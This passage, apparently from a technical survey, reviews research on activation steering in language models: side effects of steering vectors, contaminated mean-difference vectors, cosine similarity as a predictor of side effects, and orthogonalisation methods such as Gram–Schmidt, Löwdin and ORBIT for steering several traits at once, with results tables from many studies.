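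The independence assumption is unlikely to hold in real text. When Simai and colleagues applied their method to toxicity, they found that the topic of a prompt alone predicted with 71.4% accuracy whether the prompt was toxic, compared with 50% for guessing. They note that this limits how far any method can erase toxicity without destroying content.

They also tested what happens as the assumption gradually fails. They generated artificial activations from three independent random numbers and a concept with four values. A parameter α controlled how strongly the concept depended on the first number, from not at all at α = 0 to completely at α = 1. The concept was always independent of the other two numbers.

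Erasure succeeded at every α, since a nonlinear probe could predict the concept from the code only about as well as chance (25%). The two independent numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable, but the first number became harder to recover as α rose. The eraser thus removed the information that overlapped with the concept and kept the rest, which is the best possible result.

The decoder can also change a concept instead of erasing it, if it receives a different label with the same code. Simai and colleagues knew how they had generated the activations, so they could compare each changed activation with the correct one, in which only the concept differs:

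| Dependence α | Mean squared error | Error with no change | Probe detects the new concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 1.530 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 1.533 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.206 | 1.544 | 100% |

The error stayed far below the error from leaving the activation unchanged, so moderate dependence caused only moderate damage. But the error grew almost twentyfold as dependence increased, even though the probe results indicated complete erasure at every level. Researchers working with a real language model don't have the correct activation for comparison, and a probe for the target concept would not detect this damage to the rest of the activation.

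## Adding one steering vector: when other concepts move too

Like erasure, steering can accidentally change other concepts. For example, steering a model to be more concise may also change how accurate or polite it is, even if the directions for these three concepts are nearly orthogonal.

### Contrastive activation addition

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard method, *contrastive activation addition* (CAA), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. It has four steps:

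1. Collect multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and the other shows its opposite.
2. Run the model on each question twice, once with the letter of each answer at the end, and record the activation at that letter.
3. Subtract the second activation from the first and average the results over all questions. This gives the steering vector, which is a mean difference.
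4. Add a multiple of the vector at one layer while the model writes its response, at every token after the user's prompt.

The method relies on two assumptions. The first is that the average contains only the intended behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues argue that pairing cancels "other confounding variables". It does cancel the question's topic, which is the same in both runs, but anything that consistently differs between the two answers stays in the average. For example, they note that activations always separate by answer letter. This difference cancels only if answer A shows the behaviour as often as answer B does.

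The other assumption is that adding the vector changes nothing else. To check this, Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 on 570 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and found no significant change. But larger multiples of the vector made the model's writing worse, so they limited how strongly they steered.

### Three sources of side effects

Overlap between concept directions is one reason other concepts move. In the two-concept example, adding a multiple of the truth direction u affects formality only if later layers read formality with a direction that has a nonzero dot product with u, whether that is the formality direction v or another.

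A contaminated vector is a different problem. Suppose that the true statements in the training examples are more formal, with an average b of 0.5, and the false ones have an average of −0.5. The mean difference is then 2u + v. Half of it, u + 0.5v, raises truth by the same amount as u, but it also raises formality itself:

| Vector added | Truth, read with f | Formality, read with g | Formality, read with v |
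|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, u | +1 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Contaminated, u + 0.5v | +1 | +0.5 | +1.1 |

Adding a steering vector for one concept can shift another even when the two concepts' directions are orthogonal. The language and gender directions were orthogonal in the French and English texts, but adding half the mean difference, (1, 0.6), would still raise the gender coordinate by 0.6.

Steering can also push activations outside their normal range. In the two-concept example, a is always +1 or −1, so adding 3u to a true statement gives a = 4, which no text produces. Many models also rescale each activation to a standard length before passing it to a layer. If an activation is (1, 1), with two concepts along orthogonal axes, adding 3 to the first coordinate gives (4, 1). Rescaling this to the original length gives about (1.37, 0.34), so the second concept loses two thirds of its strength even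 though the steering vector was orthogonal to it.

### Evidence on contaminated vectors

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately contaminated steering vectors. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and grouped the instructions in its examples into five topics. They built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. Each steering vector was the average activation for a concept minus the average over all the concepts. A language model scored the steered responses from 0 to 2 on how well they expressed the concept, how well they followed the instruction and how fluently they read. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three.

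With the skewed training set, the score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306, and the cosine between the steering vector and the topic direction reached 0.849. Subtracting the vector's component along the topic direction restored the score to 0.583, so that component caused the loss.

Researchers rarely know which direction to subtract. Xenos and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the vector that lies in directions where the target concept's examples vary more than those of other concepts, measured from a common centre. Without using topic labels, this method reduced the vector's cosine with the topic direction to 0.071 and gave a score of 0.543. It should work for contaminants such as topic, which also vary among the examples of other concepts, but it cannot detect a contaminant that appears only with the target.

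A steering vector can also pick up the difference between answer labels instead of the intended concept. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers vectors meant to improve a model's reasoning about whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Researchers might build such a vector by subtracting the average activation for questions the model gets wrong from the average for those it gets right. If the model makes most of its mistakes on contradictions, the vector is roughly the difference between "entailment" and "contradiction", and adding it pushes the model to answer "entailment" whether or not that is correct. A vector from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, failed in the same way.

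Bhattarai and Alhanai tested a signal-to-noise ratio that can identify some poorly estimated vectors. It divides the squared length of the mean difference by the total variance within the two classes. Across six models and 38 datasets, the ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the vector steered the model. In artificial data with a known concept direction, the ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the estimated vector matched that direction, but at about zero with the largest overlap between features. Recovering the direction well therefore mattered more than low overlap. However, a high ratio can't rule out contamination, because a consistent difference in topic or style also lengthens the mean difference.

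### Evidence on activations outside their normal range

*Why Steering Works* (2026) models the loss of ability under steering with a "validity" factor. The factor is high near the activations that ordinary text produces and falls as steering moves activations away from them.

The path an activation takes during steering can matter as well as the distance it moves. When a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, a straight line from one day to another cuts across the middle, where ordinary activations don't lie. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares steering along straight and curved paths on questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Steering along the curve moved the model's answers smoothly from one day to the next, while straight-line steering produced output probabilities far from those the model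 normally gives.

Keeping activations at their original length isn't enough to prevent the damage. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares two methods that both preserve length but rotate individual tokens' activations by different amounts. The two methods differed in how well they preserved text quality.

Standard tests can also miss this kind of damage. In experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that amplifying a personality trait made text less coherent sooner and more steeply than suppressing it did. Declines in knowledge or fluency didn't predict the loss of coherence. An unchanged MMLU score, as in the original CAA experiments, is therefore only weak evidence that steering did no harm.

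### Does cosine similarity predict side effects?

If overlap were the main cause of side effects, researchers could predict them from the cosine between two steering vectors. In favor of this view, overlapping vectors do tend to have related effects, and the effects can be small and regular. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *PERSONA*, a method for controlling a model's personality. They estimated vectors for ten traits and describe them as approximately orthogonal, although some pairs had large cosines, such as 0.75 for "calm" and "dependable".

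To test what overlap does, they added the vector for "nervous", which has a cosine of 0.60 with the one for "careless". A language model scored both traits from 0 to 100:

| Steering strength | Nervous | Careless | Rise in careless, relative to nervous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 | |
| 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 | 24% |
| 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 | 18% |

The side effect had the same sign as the cosine but was much smaller than we might expect from the overlap. Adding the "careless" vector at strength 1 raised the careless score by 81 points. If the two vectors have similar lengths, adding the "nervous" vector at strength 2 moves the activations about 1.2 times as far in the "careless" direction, yet it raised the score by only 15 points. Later layers therefore probably don't measure carelessness along the steering vector's own direction. They may use something closer to a filter, as in the two-concept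 example.

Feng and colleagues also tested "outgoing" and "compassionate", a pair they treat as independent. Changing the strength of "compassionate" by 1 moved agreeableness by 5.3 points on average and extraversion by 0.6, or 11% as much. The relative side effect for the pair with a cosine of 0.60 was only about twice as large. This comparison is rough because the model was already very agreeable, which limited how much further agreeableness could rise and so inflated the 11%.

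Side effects also added up predictably. The "inventive" vector alone raised the careless score by 0.7 points, the "nervous" vector alone raised it by 7.7, and the two together raised it by 8.4. Although the "careless" and "nervous" vectors overlap, "careless" made the model somewhat more likely to comply with harmful requests, while "nervous" made it less likely to.

### A test of 67 behaviours

A few pairs of traits can't show whether cosine similarity predicts side effects in general. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier papers disagreed about whether a vector's overlap with safety-related directions reveals its side effects. It therefore measures how steering each of many behaviours affects all the others.

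Their 67 behaviours cover areas such as coding, tutoring, emotional support and safety. They estimated a mean-difference vector for each behaviour in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept the 47–52 vectors per model that reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change. They steered with each vector at five strengths, chosen to avoid degenerate text, and generated four responses to each of 96 prompts at each strength. A separate model scored every response on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. They measured a vector's side effect on another behaviour as the slope of that behaviour's score as the vector's strength increases.

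Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22–33 side effects per vector. The median significant effect was 0.20–0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007. One pattern, in which steering made responses either more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation. Contamination could explain part of this pattern if the examples for many behaviours also had longer responses, but the experiment doesn't separate contamination from overlap.

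Many effects weren't mutual. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of the pairs with significant effects in both directions. Cosine similarity can't predict this asymmetry because it is the same whichever vector comes first.

The two side effects can easily have opposite signs if the model reads concepts along different directions from those that change them. In the two-concept example, suppose a later layer reads truth with (1, −1) and formality with (0.5, 1). Adding u then raises the formality reading by 0.5, while adding v changes the truth reading by 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Each vector still raises its own concept, and the cosine between u and v is still 0.6.

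Ong and colleagues used the cosine to predict the size and sign of side effects on behaviours left out of the fit. It explained 1–19% of the variation, depending on the model. The best of several variants, including cosines after whitening, explained at most 23%. A low cosine with a refusal direction didn't mean that a vector would leave refusals unchanged, so the cosine was also unreliable as a safety check.

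### Forecasting from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently. They fit a linear map W that predicts activations four or five layers after the steered layer from those at the steered layer. They also train a linear probe r at the later layer to predict the score for each behaviour. Both use only 1,288–2,039 ordinary responses. The predicted effect of steering vector v on a behaviour is

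r · (Wv).

This is the change in the probe's reading after the vector has passed through the layers in between. Apart from the map, the calculation is the same one that gave g·u = 0 in the two-concept example, with the steering vector replacing the pattern and the probe replacing the filter.

The table compares methods by the rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects, for steering vectors that the researchers held out:

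| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| The same, after whitening | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without the map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with the map | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast beat the plain cosine in all three models but was far from the limit. Replacing the map's predicted change in activations with the true change improved the results only a little or not at all, so most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes. The forecast was also poor at finding the largest effects. Ranking behaviours by their average response to steering worked better, so the generally sensitive behaviours are a better place to start when checking a new vector.

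The forecast was more useful for predicting whether steering would strengthen or weaken a behaviour. Among the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, its sign was correct in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. But the cosine's sign was correct in 66–75% of its own top 10%, and the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error in every model. The forecast's main advantage here is that it also covers behaviours with no working steering vector.

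A large cosine between two steering vectors is therefore a reasonable warning of side effects, and its sign often matches their direction. But a small cosine is poor evidence that steering is safe, because Ong and colleagues found significant side effects at every level of similarity in a smaller control experiment.

### Steering compared with prompting

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B to assess whether steering is worth its side effects. They measured how strongly each method made the models express up to 500 concepts. They also measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests, among others, and averaged eleven of these measures with equal weight.

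No activation method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also causing larger side effects. Side effects generally grew with steering strength, and methods that learn their vectors through training tended to do better than those that calculate them directly, such as the mean difference. This table gives results for Gemma-2-2B, with the average for English prompts first and the average for four other languages second. Each column shows the change from the unsteered model on a scale from 0 to 2:

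| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |

A-PSR learns steering vectors for all layers and adjusts their strength for each token. Responses steered with A-PSR expressed the concepts more strongly than prompted responses but addressed the instructions less well. Steering with the mean difference affected the concept equally in English and other languages, but its side effects more than doubled in the other languages. Testing only in the language of the training examples can therefore underestimate side effects in other languages.

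Weak steering sometimes improved a score that it wasn't meant to affect, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. An effect that changes sign with the vector suggests that the vector also moves another concept, through either overlap or contamination. If side effects came only from pushing activations outside their normal range, we would expect harm in both directions.

The advantage of prompting depends on the task. Prompting also did best on AxBench in the experiments by Xenos and colleagues, but on TruthfulQA their steering method scored 80.3 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 58.7 for prompting. This is compatible with the results of Yang and colleagues, who didn't test that method and measured a wider range of side effects. Panickssery and colleagues found that combining a prompt with a steering vector had a larger effect than the prompt alone for most of the behaviours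 they tested.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Comparing the angles between steering vectors also assumes that each concept has one correct vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) dispute this in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. A parameter is *non-identifiable* if different values produce the same observations.

Their argument uses the Jacobian J, a matrix that gives the approximate change in a model's output scores for a small change in an activation. Adding a small vector v changes the scores by Jv. If there is a vector n for which Jn = 0, then

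J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv,

so v and v + n have the same effect. The same is true for every multiple of n, which gives infinitely many equivalent steering vectors that point in different directions.

The angles between such vectors can be large. Suppose we can observe only what a layer reads with the truth filter f. Adding any multiple of v doesn't change this reading, because f·v = 0, so u + v = (1.6, 0.8) and u − v = (0.4, −0.8) both raise it by exactly 1. These two vectors are also orthogonal, since 1.6 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0. Someone who compared them by angle might conclude that they represent unrelated concepts.

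Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They added random orthogonal vectors to each steering vector and used separate classifiers to score the resulting text. The average change in the trait was about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. They also compared the mean difference with the direction of greatest variation in the activations. The cosines between these two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. (A small difference would also arise if neither vector had much effect on the trait.)

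The evidence for complete equivalence is weaker. A vector n with Jn = 0 shouldn't change the model's output scores, at least for small steps. But the orthogonal vectors changed the next-token scores by 0.5–1.05 times as much as steering did, altering other parts of the output while leaving the measured trait almost unchanged. Similarly, in the example above, u + v and u − v have the same effect on truth but opposite effects on formality.

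Venkatesh and Kurapath also used the activations for 200 prompts to estimate how many directions have no effect. Those activations can span at most 200 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions, so most directions would look unused regardless of how the later layers respond to them. The researchers acknowledge they didn't check whether these directions match the ones the Jacobian sends to zero.

Many vectors can have nearly the same effect on a chosen trait, so the angle between two steering vectors may reflect how researchers estimated them rather than how the concepts are related. Researchers could also reduce side effects by looking for the least disruptive way to produce the same effect. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) applies this idea in a method called COAST. For a given steering direction, COAST calculates the least disruptive change that aligns the activation with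 that direction by a required amount and keeps its length the same. It uses the statistics of ordinary activations to estimate how harmful a change in each direction would be, whereas many other steering methods implicitly treat changes in all directions as equally harmful.

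## Making steering vectors orthogonal before adding them

Users often want to change several of a model's traits at once. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer et al., 2026) gives the example of a therapy chatbot that should be warm towards patients but not sycophantic. In principle, one can add a steering vector for each trait and choose each strength separately, instead of training a new model for every combination. But if the vectors overlap, each one also moves the activation along the others. Researchers therefore often make the vectors orthogonal first. This removes the overlap, but usually not the side effects on the model's behaviour.

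### How overlap changes a sum

If u and v are unit vectors with cosine c, their sum has length √(2 + 2c). This is 1.41 if they are orthogonal, 1.79 for a cosine of 0.6 and 0.89 for a cosine of −0.6. Adding two overlapping vectors therefore changes the activation more than intended, while opposing vectors partly cancel. In the two-concept example, adding u + v raises the activation's inner product with u by 1.6 instead of 1.

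The effect grows with the number of vectors. Five unit vectors with cosines of 0.5 between them have a sum of length 3.87, compared with 2.24 for five orthogonal ones. Small overlaps matter much less. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) added three unit vectors with cosines of −0.02, 0.11 and 0.24, and the sum had a length of 1.91, compared with 1.73 for orthogonal vectors.

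Opposing vectors are harder to combine than overlapping ones. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that if two trait vectors are orthogonal, a moderate strength is enough to express both traits. If their cosine is positive, the second vector needs less strength. If the cosine is negative, no strength of the second vector expresses both traits well.

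Making vectors orthogonal doesn't make them equally long, so without rescaling, the longest vector dominates the sum. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi et al., 2026) compared mean-difference vectors for several traits in Llama-3.2-3B. The longest was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 but only 1.4 times as long at layer 14, and the trait with the longest vector varied by layer.

### Measured angles between trait vectors

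Vectors for related traits often overlap far more than random directions would. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, estimated vectors for four values that come up in climate debates, such as social justice and duties to future generations. The table compares their cosines with those from two other studies:

| Vectors | Model | Cosine | Study |
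|---|---|---|---|
| Four climate values, mean differences | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 to 0.85 | Pan and colleagues |
| The same values, trained probes | Llama-3.1-8B | Below 0.20 | Pan and colleagues |
| Coordinating with other AIs, seeking power | Llama 2 7B | 0.87 | Ogasawara and colleagues |
| Accepting correction, seeking power | Llama 2 7B | 0.75 | Ogasawara and colleagues |
| Seeking wealth, preferring immediate rewards | Llama 2 7B | 0.03 | Ogasawara and colleagues |
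| Casual tone, empathetic tone | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.46 | Ghasemi and colleagues |
| Concise tone, expert tone | Llama-3.2-3B | −0.45 | Ghasemi and colleagues |

Some of this overlap may come from the training examples rather than the traits. The vectors for accepting correction and seeking power have a cosine of 0.75, even though we would expect a model that accepts correction to seek power less. Both vectors come from multiple-choice questions in the same format, so both could include a shared feature of the questions.

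The angles also depend on the layer. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the vectors for the same two tones could be nearly orthogonal at one layer and strongly opposed at another. The table's two cosines for tones are from layer 14.

Two vectors with a small cosine can still affect the same trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compares a sycophancy vector with vectors for critical roles. The role vectors had cosines with the sycophancy vector below 0.17 in absolute value, but achieved 68–98% of its effect on sycophancy. Making the role vectors exactly orthogonal to the sycophancy vector would hardly change them.

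### Algorithms for removing overlap

Researchers use four main approaches:

- *Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation* keeps the first vector and subtracts from each later vector its components along the earlier ones. The result depends on the order. If v comes first, u becomes u − 0.6v. If u comes first, it stays the same and v becomes v − 0.6u. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tests this method on traits steered at the same layer.
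- *Löwdin orthonormalisation* changes all the vectors at once, so their order doesn't matter. It finds the orthonormal set closest to the original unit vectors. If the rows of a matrix D are the original vectors and G = DDᵀ contains their inner products (the *Gram matrix*), the new vectors are the rows of G^(−1/2)D. In the two-concept example, u and v each turn outwards by about 18 degrees.
- *Partial projection* subtracts only a share of each overlapping component, often only if the cosine exceeds a threshold.
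- *Sequential fitting* estimates each vector from activations to which the earlier vectors have already been added.

The first three approaches replace u with a multiple of u − kv, for some number k. Adding u − kv always raises truth, as read with the filter f, by 1. The effect on formality depends on how a later layer reads it:

| Method | Vector added | Formality, read with g | Formality, read with v |
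|---|---|---|---|
| None | u | 0 | +0.6 |
| Partial projection, half the component | u − 0.3v | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Löwdin | u − 0.33v | −0.33 | +0.27 |
| Gram–Schmidt, v first | u − 0.6v | −0.6 | 0 |

In this example, the Gram–Schmidt vector u − 0.6v is a multiple of the filter f, so orthogonalising a pattern is the same as steering with a probe and has the same trade-off. Whether it helps depends on how later layers read formality. It removes the side effect for a layer that uses v, but lowers b by 0.6 for a layer that uses g.

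Venkatesh and Kurapath found that many different vectors can steer a trait about equally well. Replacing v with one of these alternatives changes what Gram–Schmidt subtracts from u.

When we steer both traits together, orthogonalising may only change the strength. The two Löwdin vectors in the example add up to 0.79(u + v), which is the same as adding the original vectors at 79% strength. The first three methods only combine the original vectors, so we could get any sum they produce by adding the original vectors at different strengths. A fair test therefore has to compare the methods at similar strengths.

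### Orthogonal vectors for the Big Five traits

*Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) tested these methods on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) in LLaMA-3-8B and a Mistral model of about the same size. Its steering method comes from *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025). The method calculates mean differences between texts that show a high and a low level of each trait, with 5,000 texts at each level, and combines the differences from several layers into one vector per trait.

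They compared the original vectors with five modified versions. For LLaMA, they reported the largest cosine that remained and how much of the original signal each vector kept:

| Method | Largest remaining cosine | Signal kept |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric whitening, intended to be partial | About 0 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| Gram–Schmidt | About 0 | −1.00 to 0.63 |
| Full projection, only for cosines above 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.63 to 1.00 |
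| Half projection, only for cosines above 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| Löwdin | About 0 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

The −1.00 for Gram–Schmidt suggests that one vector came out exactly reversed. Steering towards conscientiousness and extraversion with the Gram–Schmidt vectors also lowered those traits by about 3 points. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the order of the vectors, but a simpler explanation is that the software flipped some signs, since the decomposition they used for this step can return either a vector or its negative.

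They steered one trait at a time, up in one run and down in another, while the model answered interview-style personality questions. GPT-4o-mini then scored the answers on all five traits from 1 to 5. The effect on a trait is its score after steering up minus its score after steering down, so it can't exceed 4. Each cell gives the effect on the target trait and then the largest effect on any other trait, without its sign:

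| Target trait | LLaMA, original | LLaMA, Löwdin | Mistral, original | Mistral, Löwdin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 / 3.5 | 2.9 / 3.0 | 3.3 / 3.3 | 3.1 / 2.8 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 / 2.9 | 2.9 / 2.6 | 2.2 / 2.0 | 2.4 / 2.0 |
| Extraversion | 3.0 / 3.1 | 3.0 / 2.5 | 3.1 / 3.3 | 3.3 / 3.0 |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 / 2.8 | 3.7 / 3.1 | 2.7 / 3.3 | 2.8 / 2.3 |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 / 3.1 | 3.2 / 3.1 | 0.7 / 1.2 | 0.1 / 1.1 |

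With the original vectors, the largest side effect was about as big as the intended effect. Steering LLaMA towards openness, for example, changed neuroticism more than openness. Full orthonormalisation reduced the largest side effect only slightly, from 3.1 to 2.9 in LLaMA and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Mistral, averaged over the five traits. The target effect stayed about the same. Making the vectors orthogonal therefore didn't give independent control of the traits.

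The size of the improvement is uncertain. The reported decimals are consistent with averages over only 8–10 answers per target trait, the same as the number of questions per trait in a standard questionnaire. Many effects were also close to the maximum of 4, so differences between methods may not show up. The steering method also projects each vector onto a subspace that the traits share. If this happens after orthonormalisation and the subspace has fewer than five dimensions, the five vectors added to the model can't all be orthogonal.

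Relying on a single model as judge is another problem. GPT-4o-mini may rate cheerful, energetic answers as extraverted, agreeable and emotionally stable. No choice of steering vectors would remove the resulting correlation between trait scores, because it comes from how the judge scores the text. Bhandari and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work.

All the modified vectors made LLaMA's answers less fluent than the original vectors did. For openness, the fluency score fell from 5.0 with the original vectors to about 4.4 with the Löwdin vectors when steering up, and from 3.8 to about 2.8 when steering down. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that orthogonalising removes shared components necessary for fluent text. However, the projections that left cosines of about 0.5 reduced fluency for openness by about as much as full orthonormalisation did. The scores for the original vectors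 also came from the earlier study, so differences between the experiments could explain some of the loss.

### Correcting the strengths with the Gram matrix

Pan and colleagues keep the original vectors but use the inverse of the Gram matrix to choose how much of each to add. To emphasise one value, they add the combination that has an inner product of 1 with that value's vector and 0 with all the others. In the two-concept example, this is (u − 0.6v)/0.64, which is the filter f. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) gets the same directions for three components of empathy by subtracting from each vector its projection onto the span of the other two. The result doesn't depend on the order of the vectors, but the new vectors aren't orthogonal. For example, u − 0.6v and v − 0.6u have a cosine of −0.6.

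Pan and colleagues tested the correction on Llama-3.2-3B with 200 questions about climate change. Judges compared each steered response with an unsteered one and chose which put more emphasis on a given value. A result of 50% means that steering made no difference:

| Vectors | Corrected | Target value | Other values | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | No | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points |
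| | Yes | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points |
| First principal component | No | 53.3% | 49.6% | 3.7 points |
| | Yes | 57.5% | 49.5% | 7.8 points |
| Trained probes | No | 55.5% | 49.7% | 5.8 points |

The correction more than doubled the difference for the mean-difference vectors, but mostly by making the model emphasise the other values less than it did without steering. Before the correction, steering had almost no average effect on them. This is what happens in the two-concept example if the model reads formality with g: the original vector leaves formality alone, and the corrected one lowers it. A user who wants to emphasise one value at the expense of the others may like this result, but it isn't independent control. The gain for the principal components is cleaner, since the target value rose and the others stayed near 50%. (In both cases, the average could hide opposite changes in individual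 values.)

### Sequential Adaptive Steering

Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, report much larger gains from sequential fitting. Their method, *Sequential Adaptive Steering*, has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the first trait and use its weights as the steering vector.
2. Add this vector at random strengths and record the activations at a later layer. Mix them with activations from runs without steering.
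3. Train the probe for the second trait on this mixture, then repeat the process for the remaining traits.

The random strengths add variation that carries no information about the second trait, so the probe learns to ignore it. In the two-concept example, adding random multiples of v to the activations pushes a truth probe to be orthogonal to v, which makes it a multiple of f. Unlike Gram–Schmidt, the method accounts for the effects of the intervening layers on the first vector, because the recorded activations include them. But the result still depends on the order in which the probes are trained, because the first probe is not adjusted for the later ones.

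Hoppe and colleagues tried to raise extraversion and neuroticism and lower agreeableness in LLaMA-3-8B, all at once. GPT-4 scored each trait from 1 to 5. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable:

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Independent probes | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
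| Sequential probes | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |
| Sequential probes at random layers | 3.30 | 2.92 | 3.83 | 14.79 |

Sequential probes changed every target trait more than independent probes did, with a much smaller increase in perplexity. They also had much lower cosines with one another, but this may not be the reason for the improvement, because Hoppe and colleagues didn't test independent probes after ordinary orthogonalisation. Even sequential probes had almost no effect at random layers, so the choice of layer was at least as important. Independent probes may also have been a weak baseline, since probe weights often steer worse than mean differences.

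### ORBIT

ORBIT, the method that Ghasemi and colleagues propose, rotates activations instead of adding a fixed vector. For each trait, it takes the mean difference and one further direction in which the training examples vary. It then calculates an orthonormal basis for the subspace that all these directions span. At each token, ORBIT does the following:

1. It takes the inner product of the activation with each trait vector. Traits with a positive result need no change. The others get a weight equal to the size of their negative result.
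2. It adds up the trait vectors with these weights to get a target direction.
3. It turns the part of the activation inside the subspace to point in the target direction, without changing its length. The rest of the activation stays the same.
4. Optionally, it adds a further push towards the traits that need it.

ORBIT's basis is orthogonal, but the trait vectors that determine the target direction still overlap. ORBIT's success therefore isn't evidence that orthogonal trait vectors work better.

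On pairs of traits such as empathy and deception, Llama-3.2-3B steered with ORBIT averaged 4.0 out of 10 on the target traits, compared with 2.5 for adding the mean differences and 1.8 for no steering. The gains were smaller for tones, and with three tones at once ORBIT did slightly worse than addition in two of the three models. GPT-4o-mini judged all these responses, but Ghasemi and colleagues rescored one set of results with a second judge from another company, which largely agreed.

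They also combined separate rotations for each trait in simpler ways. One version is close to Gram–Schmidt, because it keeps only the part of each rotation's change that is perpendicular to the previous trait's directions:

| Method | Empathy | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.75 | 1.94 |
| Average of the separate rotations | 7.25 | 2.00 |
| Perpendicular parts only, empathy first | 7.56 | 2.00 |
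| Perpendicular parts only, sycophancy first | 7.25 | 2.00 |
| ORBIT | 8.75 | 3.44 |

Removing the overlap did little better than averaging the rotations, and neither increased sycophancy noticeably. Much of ORBIT's advantage comes from the optional push. Across pairs of traits in Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 3.5 with the push and 2.4 without it. Adding mean differences scored at most 2.2 at any strength.

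Ghasemi and colleagues scored only the traits they were steering, so their main results don't measure side effects on other traits. However, ORBIT can move two traits in opposite directions. When the researchers steered towards a casual tone and away from an expert one, the casual score rose from 1.5 to 8.2 and the expert score fell from 7.3 to 1.4. Coherence fell from 95 to 84 out of 100.

### Changing the coordinates instead of the vectors

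Ogasawara and colleagues also use the word "orthogonalise", but their method leaves the steering vectors unchanged. It starts from *parameterised steering*, which sets an activation's inner product with a trait vector to a chosen value instead of adding a fixed amount. If two trait vectors overlap, setting the inner product with one changes the inner product with the other. Suppose we take the activation h = (1.3, 0.4) from the two-concept example and set its inner product with u to −1, then its inner product with v to 0.5. The second step raises the inner product with u from −1 to −0.53.

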